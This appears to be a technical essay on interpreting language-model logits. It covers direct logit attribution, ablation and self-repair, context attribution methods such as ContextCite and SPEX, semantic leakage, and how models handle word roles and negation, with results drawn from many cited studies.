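In the fish and bird example, we can remove "fish" by subtracting its term from every logit, which leaves the term for "bird" unchanged, or by deleting the word and running the model again. If the weights are attention weights that sum to one, deleting "fish" leaves "bird" with all the attention. The weight on "bird" rises from 0.25 to 1, and the word's contribution to the "fly" logit rises from 0.50 to 2.00.

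| | Swim | Float | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Subtract the term for fish | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Delete fish and run again | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the term for "fish" lowers the log-probability of "swim" by 0.70 bits, while deleting the word lowers it by 2.09 bits. The difference arises because "fish" also reduces the attention on "bird", an effect that no term in the sum includes. The gap is larger in the one-layer model that handles negation. There, "not" contributes zero to every logit, so subtracting its term changes nothing, but deleting it from "not good" moves the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" from −2 to +2.

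### Direct and indirect effects

The same problem arises inside the model. Direct logit attribution (DLA) treats each head or layer as a feature. It applies the contribution formula to what that head or layer added to the residual stream at the last position, with the final scale frozen, and credits the head or layer with the result.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U(a + R(a)), where a is the head's output and R(a) is everything the later layers compute. The first part, W_U a, is the head's direct effect. Wendler calls the second part, W_U R(a), the indirect effect, but R(a) wouldn't disappear without the head, because the later layers also read the rest of the residual stream. To measure the head's effect through those layers, we have to compare R(a) with its value when a is replaced.

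McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the effects as comparisons of this kind. Suppose we replace a component's output z with some other vector z′:

- The **total effect** is the change in the logit when all later layers are free to respond to z′.
- The **direct effect** is the change when every other component's output stays at its original value.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the later components respond to z′, but z itself keeps its place in the final sum.

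With the final scale frozen, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. DLA gives the direct effect of replacing z with zeros, with the sign reversed. An ablation measures the total effect, so the two agree only if the later layers' responses add nothing to the logit.

### Heads that erase other heads

Later layers may remove what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

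The projection ratio, (x · b) / ‖b‖², measures how much of a head's output b is still present in a residual stream vector x. It is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together they typically remove 90.7% of it.

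Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to the first head by subtracting its output from the vectors that the third layer's heads copy, while leaving it in the rest of the stream. The projection ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on these heads reading the first head's output.

They next compared the first head's and the erasing heads' contributions to the log-odds between the model's top two tokens, at every position in 30 texts. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading the first head's output. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads removed about 61% of the first head's contribution on average. If DLA attributes 1 logit to the first head, about 0.39 is left after this erasure.

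Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which DLA is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and DLA assigns the first-layer head a substantial contribution to this difference. But when they computed the head's output from unrelated text instead, its contribution hardly changed. The same happened with "State" after "Michigan", "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist" and a double underscore in Python code. Other heads also had large contributions on these prompts, but those changed greatly when computed from unrelated text.

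The head directly contributes to these predictions in the sense defined above, since its term is part of the final sum, although Janiak and colleagues conclude that it does not. The test rules out that the head favours "bottom" because of the cupboard. Its contribution is nearly constant, and later heads cancel most of it. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers, one of the remedies they recommend, would expose such a constant.

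The study covers one head in one small model. Similar cancellation appears elsewhere. In Gemma-2B, for example, the first attention layer offsets the last token's own embedding. These cases don't show how common such cancellation is.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, ablating the layer does less damage than its direct effect suggests. One would expect at least as much damage, because later layers also lose an input that they may need.

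The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, it replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output from a different prompt, repeated this with 15 alternatives, and measured the centred logit of the token the intact model ranked first. It also measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement, to show where any compensation came from.

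After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this the Hydra effect. The late feed-forward layers also compensated. In the intact model, these layers lower the top token's logit, but they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is removed. By layer 23 of 32, this weaker lowering accounted for nearly all the compensation.

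The compensation was quite regular in the middle of the network. Layer 23's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its ablation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 2 logits would then seem to contribute only about 0.6 when measured by ablation.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why ablation gives the same result for erasure and repair. One component writes x, and a later one adds f to it. If f = −x, the later component always erases x, so the output is zero whether or not the first component is ablated. If f is normally zero but supplies x whenever x is missing, the output is always x. Ablating the first component has no effect in either case, although its contribution reaches the output only in the second case.

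In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated the test with single heads and ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 to the correct token's logit but lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

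Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was far less regular than in the factual prompts. For the same head, there was almost no compensation on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments on Pythia-410M, some heads had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating them.

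Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from later heads or neurons. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller scale and the other contributions get larger. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A decomposition that treats the scale as frozen misses this effect, which can offset more than half of a head's contribution.

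Rushing and Nanda cap each value between 0 and 100% and estimate that this mechanism restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the number as a rough indication, and elsewhere describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. A few neurons account for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect, but in a Pythia model the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

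Reduced erasure also contributes to self-repair in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the model on sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn, which should end with a name mentioned earlier. It ablated three heads that copy the right name and attributed 39% of the resulting self-repair to two heads that normally lower the logits of copied names.

It is unclear why models do this. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network, so its training never involved missing parts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. If so, a missing contribution leaves more error for later layers to correct. They also note that some heads don't seem to be repaired, such as those that look up what followed an earlier copy of the current token.

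The newest model in these experiments is Llama-7B, from 2023, so we don't know how strongly current models compensate. Even if we did, ablation would still make the original head look irrelevant, and DLA would make it look essential, whenever a backup takes over completely. The head did produce the prediction in the intact run, but the model would have made the same prediction without it. Similarly, deleting either "hocus" or "pocus" before "magic" changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the logit for "magic" by 2.30.

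### Additive but not linear

Researchers sometimes justify DLA and the logit lens by pointing out that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* grants that a late state is the sum of everything the earlier layers added, but argues that this doesn't make the stream linear in a useful sense. If we add a vector v to the stream halfway through, every later layer receives a different input and adds something different. The change in the final state therefore depends on the rest of the stream, whereas in a usefully linear stream it would be v or some simple function of v.

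Suppose the stream is a single number, x, and a later layer adds −max(0, x) to it. Adding 1 to x before that layer leaves the output at 0 if x is 2, but raises the output from −2 to −1 if x is −2. The same intervention has an effect of 0 in one context and 1 in another, even though the layer only adds to the stream.

Hewitt also notes that by the same standard, a network without residual connections would count as linear. Its last state is a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. So the sum alone can't make the logit lens valid. He accepts that the logits, before softmax, are linear in the final state, but not that we can infer anything about the middle layers from this.

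I think the comparison understates how useful the transformer's sum is, because in the other network only one term is nonzero. Every layer of a transformer has its own term, and any change in the logits must appear in one of those terms or in the final scale. This lets us locate an intervention's effects afterwards, though not predict them. McGrath and colleagues relied on this when they traced the compensation for layer 18 to layer 20.

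Hewitt's position allows such uses. He acknowledges that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes behaviour in the intended way, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find functions that respond well to additions. But he argues that the architecture doesn't guarantee that a method will work, so each method has to be judged by its results.

### The same feature in different contexts

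*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) tested how consistent such results are for learned features. It used three types of sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12.

In the contribution formula, only a feature's activation and the frozen scale change with the context, so the feature's direct contributions to any two candidate tokens always have the same ratio. If the feature affected the logits only directly, removing it would always shift them in the same direction, by an amount that varies with the context.

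For each feature, Hoang and colleagues took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They replaced the stream vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers twice, once with the feature and once without it, then recorded the difference in every logit. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the autoencoder's error out of the comparison.

One of the two groups of features studied came from a task about which country a city is in. The other consisted of features active on nearly all examples of tasks that depend on the prompt, such as repeating what followed an earlier copy of a random sequence. The last row of the table counts a feature once for each combination of task and autoencoder in which it was selected.

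| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | A few shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country, ReLU autoencoder | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| City and country, TopK autoencoder | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| City and country, Matryoshka autoencoder | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all three | 239 | 3 | 1% |

The inconsistent features still matter for the model's performance. In one task, the model has to find trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features at random left it at 93.6% on average. A feature involved in copying can be expected to have no direction of its own, since it must help to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

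The test for a consistent direction is strict because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary. A feature that reliably supports "France" can fail if its effects on unrelated tokens vary. Most of the features in the ReLU autoencoder fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues defined, though the study covers only one layer of one small model. A feature in the last layer should behave more like the formula because much less computation follows it. Still, for features in the middle of a model, a list of promoted tokens is a poor predictor of the effect of removing them.

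### Fitting a sum to deletions

Another approach is to start from deletions and look for the sum that predicts them best. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this to find out which sentences of a context led a model to make a given statement. The method needs only the model's probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset, with each source equally likely to stay or go. Delete the rest and compute the probability p that the model gives to its original statement.
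3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), since a weighted sum can take any value and a probability can't.
4. Repeat this for perhaps 32 to 256 subsets, then fit the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · v_i

where v_i is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it went. The weight w_i is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This lets it work with fewer deletions than there are sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure for single tokens.

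Here the log-odds compare the statement with everything else the model might have written, whereas earlier sections compared two candidates. A statement of many tokens usually has a tiny probability p, so its log-odds are almost equal to log p.

For "hocus pocus", deleting either word alone from the full text gives that word a score of zero, because the other word is still there. Random deletion sometimes leaves only one of the two words, so a least-squares fit gives each a weight of 1.15.

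| Words kept | True change | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.58 |
| Either one | 2.30 | 1.73 |
| Both | 2.30 | 2.88 |

The fit shows that both words matter, which deleting one word at a time does not, and it explains two thirds of the variation. But every prediction is off by 0.58, and no other pair of weights gives a smaller total squared error.

Such clashes may be uncommon among whole sentences. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences account for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Fitting to 32 deletions was enough to find them. In general, few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed.

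To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made new random deletions from the context and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, with up to 1,000 examples from each. The correlations were high, and with only 32 deletions ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and single deletions. Attention-based scores were nearly as good for Llama but did poorly for Phi. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

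This is good evidence that a sum can predict the effects of deletions, with two reservations. A rank correlation measures only whether the predicted changes are in the right order, so it can be high even if they are much too large or too small. The test deletions, like the ones used for fitting, also remove about half the context, so a weight describes a sentence's average effect in these shortened texts, which may differ from its effect in the full text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to estimate the effect in the full text, and studies how few model runs are enough to estimate the effects of all single deletions at once.

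Scores that come from inside the model can also be checked against deletions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It tested two recent models, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Scores correlated less with ablation effects when all tokens were included, probably because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates. The scores are therefore more useful for finding the few tokens that matter than for ranking the rest.

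### Searching for interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a sum over single words goes wrong. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the positive effect comes from "never" and "fails" together. Additive methods give each word a positive score, though either word alone would normally count against the film.

One remedy is to give combinations of words their own terms. Kang and colleagues write the model's output as

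f = Σ_S F_S · (±1)

where S runs over all sets of inputs, including the empty set and single words. The sign is positive if the text keeps an even number of the inputs in S, and negative if it keeps an odd number. For "hocus pocus", the empty set has the coefficient 1.725, and each word and the pair have −0.575. These four numbers reproduce every row of the table exactly.

Finding the sets of words that matter is hard because there are so many candidates. With 1,000 words there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, too many to fit a coefficient for each. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each involves few inputs, typically fewer than five. It masks words according to a plan derived from an error-correcting code. When the plan switches certain words on or off, a term's sign flips or stays the same depending on which of those words the term contains,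 so the pattern of flips identifies the words in the term. Because of the error-correcting code, SPEX can recover the right set even when some of the signs are unclear.

Kang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on questions that require counting or arithmetic. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per example. On long inputs, SPEX beat the best additive methods by up to 20%. On short inputs, methods that fit all interactions up to a fixed size were also competitive, but the computation they need rises steeply with input length.

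So interactions help, but additive scores still account for much of the effect of random deletions. Kang and colleagues found the improvement on tasks they had chosen for needing interactions, and the film-review test used a classifier rather than a next-token model. With their settings, SPEX takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model for 1,000 inputs, compared with a few dozen or a few hundred for ContextCite. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer runs than SPEX.

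On the Wikipedia questions, the interactions SPEX found tended to involve the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these human labels are a flat list, so they can show that SPEX found the right pieces of text but not that it combined them correctly.

Related work writes the model's output as a sum of terms called interactions, each of which counts only when all the words in a set are present, or when any of them is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) cites a theorem that such a sum can match the model's output on every masked version of a prompt. A prompt of ten words has 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 possible sets, so an exact fit is always available, whatever the model does. The finding that most of the terms are negligible is more informative.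 *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) puts the usual number of non-negligible interactions at 50 to 150 per prompt.

Interactions between inputs inside the model also need to be tested to see whether they affect its answers. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) takes tasks with three inputs, A, B and C, and splits the state at the last token into an average, a term for each input and a term for each combination of inputs. Subtracting the term for B and C, or for C and A, and then running the remaining layers barely changed the model's accuracy. Accuracy changed drastically after subtracting the term for A and B at layer 15, or the term for all three inputs at layer 18. The model's answers therefore depended on only some of the combinations present in its state.

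### Ablations create unnatural inputs

Deletion is an imperfect test of these methods because, as Rushing and Nanda warn, an ablated model may be in an internal state that no text could produce. Training did not expose the later layers to such states, so their response may reveal little about what they do normally.

Rushing and Nanda measured how often ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the final normalisation scale and so amplified the remaining logits. On the tokens where the head contributed most, this happened in 91% of cases when they replaced its output with its output from another text, 99% with its average output and 100% with zeros. For another head in the same model, replacing a helpful output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token. They recommend avoiding zeros, freezing the normalisation during an ablation, or changing only the path between two chosen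 components.

Deleting text has similar problems. A passage that has lost half its sentences may refer to people it never introduced, and deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Using a placeholder instead avoids this, but adds a symbol that most models rarely see. Models may also fill in what is missing. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, and looks for the attention heads responsible by making groups of heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding positions. To the extent that a model can reconstruct a word from its neighbours, deleting the word will understate how much the model uses it.

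Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence, as in the interaction test for "not good", keeps the input natural, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing "fish" to "frog" might hardly affect the logit of "swim", while changing it to "horse" could lower it a lot, and neither number is the effect of "fish" on its own.

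## Which behaviour additive word associations predict

Instead of splitting the logits of one prompt, we can ignore the model's internals and check how much of its behaviour a crude additive rule predicts. According to this rule, a candidate's score is its overall frequency plus its associations with the words present:

score(v) = log p(v) + Σ_k s(v, w_k)

Each s(v, w) is a fixed number, such as the PMI between the two words. The rule has no attention weights and ignores word order, so it can't represent who did what to whom. It would be a poor theory of a transformer, but it makes predictions that can fail:

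- Two texts with the same words, such as "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog", lead to the same predictions for the next word.
- A word raises its associates by the same amount wherever it appears, even in a statement about someone else.
- "Not" changes the log-odds between two candidates by the same amount in every sentence.
- Between two equally frequent words, one that fits the topic but makes the sentence impossible beats an unrelated one that makes sense.

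### Frequency, n-grams and similarity

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested a richer version of the rule on 1,418 model instances, counting each saved stage of training separately. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, several GPT-2 models, and 18 small models trained for the study. Twelve of the small models use Mamba or RWKV, which are not transformers.

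The test items were words in ordinary web sentences that none of the models had seen in training. For about 78,000 such words, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to the log-probability that the model gave the actual word, using three predictors:

- **Frequency:** the log-probability of the word without any context.
- **5-gram probability:** the log-probability of the word given the four words before it, estimated from counts in a training corpus. Where the corpus lacks the full sequence, the estimate falls back on a shorter one.
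- **Similarity:** the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. The vectors come from fastText, a separate method for learning word vectors.

The similarity predictor is the closest to our rule. Because inner products are linear, it is a sum of fixed associations, apart from scaling.

All the models went through the same phases:

| Phase of training | Frequency | 5-gram probability | Similarity |
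|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips briefly in some models |
| 3 | Settles | Settles | Settles |

When the effect of frequency peaked, the three predictors explained 86 to 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. The share they explained then fell, especially in the largest models, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below 50% in any model. It was almost the same on words left out of the regression.

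These figures overstate what order-free associations can explain, because a 5-gram probability depends on the order of the preceding words and can treat "not good" as a unit. The growing weight of the 5-gram term is therefore evidence against our rule. That weight grew most in the larger models, where the weight of frequency also fell most. Similarity to the context still had an effect throughout training after controlling for 5-gram probability and frequency.

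### Semantic leakage

If associations work regardless of relevance, an irrelevant word should still make the words associated with it more likely in the output. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

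They wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each with a concept that might leak, such as "koalas". Each prompt has a control without the concept, usually just the second sentence ("His favorite food is"). A prompt scores 1 if its output is more similar to the concept than the control's output is, 0 if less similar, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage.

Without leakage, the Leak-Rate should be about 50%. If a share q of the prompts leak and the rest are coin tosses, the Leak-Rate is 50% + q/2, so a rate of 75% means that half the prompts leak.

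Gonen and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and ten models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, generating ten outputs per prompt at each of four sampling temperatures. Across the 13 models, the Leak-Rate was 67 to 78% when they computed similarity with BERTScore, 61 to 72% with SentenceBERT, and 73 to 86% with OpenAI's embeddings.

Similarity scores could favour outputs that a reader wouldn't consider related, so two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared the outputs of two models. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71 to 77% for the automatic measures, so the leakage is real. The two mostly agreed with each other (Kendall's τ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with BERTScore was only 0.39, so an automatic score is a rough guide to any single output.

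Idioms are a good test of the rule, because the rule predicts that "green" has the same effect whether or not it refers to a colour. After a sentence about giving someone the green light for a project, GPT-3.5 described the envelope of an invitation as bright green.

Word associations alone don't explain why instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base models. The difference was significant in all but one pair. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "eucalyptus leaves" is more specific than "pizza". They wrote the prompts to provoke leakage, so the Leak-Rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

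Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the same prompts and 720 new ones about colours on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. These are the Leak-Rates by BERTScore:

| Parameters | Original prompts | Colour prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69% | 61% |
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 72% |
| 3 billion | 83% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 73% |

The smallest model leaks least here, but leakage doesn't increase steadily with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model's high scores come mostly from repetition. For example, after "tangerine orange" icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The same model had the lowest SentenceBERT score on the original prompts.

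The smallest model also used the context less in general. It continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house was painted black, green, brown or orange. Less leakage in this model may therefore mean only that the first sentence had little influence of any kind.

### When the preference belongs to someone else

Liking yellow is at least weak evidence about a person, so a model might leak because it is trying to build a profile of him. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the preference to a different person. They compared three versions of 246 prompts:

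- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and instruction-tuned variants of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The Leak-Rate barely changed between versions. It stayed above 50% for every model in the third version, and four of the nine models leaked more when the people differed than when they matched.

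Keeping track of which property belongs to which person is called binding. Our rule has no binding, so "koalas" adds the same amount to "eucalyptus" whoever likes them, which fits this result well. But a model that does bind the preference to Henry could also produce it, for several reasons:

- The control for the third version is "Michael's favorite food is", without the first sentence. Any sentence about animals might bring the output closer to "koalas", whichever animal it mentions. One line of the paper's appendix describes a control that keeps the sentence and says "animals" instead, but the listed controls leave it out.
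- Neighbouring sentences in real text are usually connected. A writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's favourite food may be leading up to something, so even a perfect predictor might make koala-related foods more likely.
- The Leak-Rate counts how often the output moves towards the concept and ignores how far. Two versions could have equal rates even if the effect is much stronger in one of them.

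Chen and colleagues are right that leakage doesn't require a profile of one person. To show that attribution makes no difference, we would need to compare a prompt like "Henry likes koalas. Michael likes mice. Michael's favorite food is" with one that swaps the names in the first two sentences. Both prompts contain the same words, so the additive rule predicts the same answer. If the model tracks who likes which animal, the answer should change from something like cheese to something like eucalyptus.

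The second experiment measures the size of the shift in the model's predictions as well as its direction. It uses 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. After a sentence like "Someone walked past a cosmetics store.", it compares the next-token probabilities of female words, such as "She", and male words, such as "He". The table shows how far the concept moved the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender, relative to a control sentence.

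| Base model | Person engages with the concept | Concept is only nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 |

On average, shopping at the store multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by 2.2, and walking past it multiplies them by 1.9. A fixed association predicts equal effects, while a model that used only what the person does would show almost no effect for walking past. The results are much closer to the fixed association's prediction.

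The averages hide some variation that fixed numbers can't produce. In Llama 3.2 3B, male-associated concepts had nearly twice the effect when they were only nearby (0.45 against 0.24), while in Qwen they had about a third of the effect (0.08 against 0.22). The controls also differ in how closely they match the original sentence. "Someone shopped at some store" keeps most of it, but the control for walking past the store, "Someone was walking down the street", leaves out the store. If stories that mention cosmetics stores are more often about women, part of the shift is good prediction.

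### Who did what to whom

In most sentences, the word that fits the events also fits the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used sentences in which the two conflict. Here are four endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

| Ending | Possible? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes, and typical | Yes |
| guest | Yes, but unusual | No |
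| medication | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No |

The tests covered 35 base models from ten families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than an impossible ending, though less reliably when the impossible ending was a related word. No model did better than chance in comparisons like "guest" against "medication". Training improved the Pythia models on every other comparison but never raised their performance on this one above chance, and the larger models if anything got worse.

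A regression on the English sentences supports the additive rule in more detail. Models were more likely to favour the possible word when it was frequent and related to the context, and less likely to favour it when the impossible word was frequent and related. But people's ratings of how typical each event was also had an effect after controlling for frequency and relatedness, so the models had learned something about who usually does what.

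The Mandarin sentences come closer to a test of roles, because both nouns come before the verb. After a student and a maths problem, the verb can be "solved" or "baffled", but "baffled" would mean that the student baffled the problem. "Baffled" fits both nouns if we ignore which is the subject. The models tended to favour "solved" over verbs like this, although association and frequency alone could explain that. When the choice was between "baffled" and "hung", a strange but possible thing to do with a maths problem, the models favoured "baffled" at least half the time.

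These sets are small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. Both words in the hardest pairs are poor continuations, so a model can rank "medication" above "guest" without being likely to produce either. Still, the models' errors here are clearly biased towards associated words.

Names show where the rule breaks down. Take the earlier example "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to". To leave out the associations of particular names, suppose each name in the context adds s to its own logit and t to the logit of every other name. "Lee" appears twice and "Evelyn" once, so the totals are

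Lee: 2s + t

Evelyn: s + 2t

any other name: 3t

If s is larger than t, "Lee" ranks first. If s is smaller, every name that isn't in the sentence ranks above both "Lee" and "Evelyn". "Evelyn" always ranks between "Lee" and those other names, so the rule can never rank it first. *Copy Suppression* found that GPT-2, however, has heads that copy the right name.

This example rules out fixed additive contributions, but not every rule that ignores word order, because "choose the name that appears exactly once" also gives "Evelyn". Testing word order requires two prompts with the same words in different orders, such as "Lee gave a grape to Evelyn. The grape now belongs to" and the same text with the names swapped. The correct answer differs between the two prompts, but a rule that ignores word order must give the same answer to both.

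The association between "Karla" and "herself" is enough to predict the reflexive pronoun after "Karla could listen to", so GPT-2 XL's success on such sentences doesn't show that it tracks reference. A better test would compare "Karla says that David admires" with "David says that Karla admires", where the correct reflexive pronoun depends on who is admiring.

### Negation

The interaction test showed that fixed contributions can't represent negation, so any success with "not" is evidence that a model does more than add associations. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, it compared the logits of two answers, one correct without "not" and the other correct with it.

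| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | "Not" moves the log-odds the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The models got about half of the negated prompts wrong, but "not" had an effect in the right direction 95 to 98% of the time. If "not" contributed the same amount to each answer's logit whatever word came after it, its effect could be in the right direction at most half the time on a set that tests every pair of answers both ways. In such a set, "not an amphibian" should favour "dog" over "frog", and "not a mammal" should favour "frog" over "dog". The 162 questions behind these prompts may not be balanced like this, but such a high rate is still hard to explain unless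 the models somehow combine "not" with the word after it.

With only two answers to choose from, every error selects the associated word, so the errors alone don't prove that association caused them. An intervention by Zhou and colleagues provides better evidence. They blocked the later attention layers from reading anything except the first token and the current one, and accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer to start from was chosen on the same prompts, but they suggest that late attention heads promote words associated with "amphibian" even after earlier layers have processed "not".

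In the middle layers, some attention outputs directly promoted alternatives to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". The logit is still a sum in these cases, but one of its terms comes from a phrase rather than a single word. Outputs that promoted alternatives appeared for more than 80% of the prompts in Llama 3.1, and outputs that lowered the logits of words related to the negated concept appeared for more than 30%. The criterion was generous, since one matching token in any of nine layers was enough.

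Newer models have trouble with negation too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model answers correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and added a negation: "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was still in the right category 87 to 98% of the time, for instance another city.

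Some of the repeated answers may be reasonable, since a reader might take such an odd question for a mistake. But repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer, which suggests that negation lowers that answer's log-odds by only a limited amount. For example, if negation lowers the log-odds of "Madrid" over "Paris" by 4, "Paris" becomes more likely than "Madrid" if the log-odds started at 3, but "Madrid" remains more likely if they started at 6.

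In the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, negation changes the state at the last position in almost the same direction for every question, with an average cosine of 0.85 to the mean change. But this change affects the logits largely through later layers, which respond differently to each question. One head normally attends to tokens such as "Spain", which carry information about the answer. Its attention to those tokens falls from 36% to 9% when negation succeeds, but only from 38% to 17% when it fails. The effect is to lower the logit of "Madrid" in a question about Spain and of "Paris" in one about France, which no fixed term for "not" could do.

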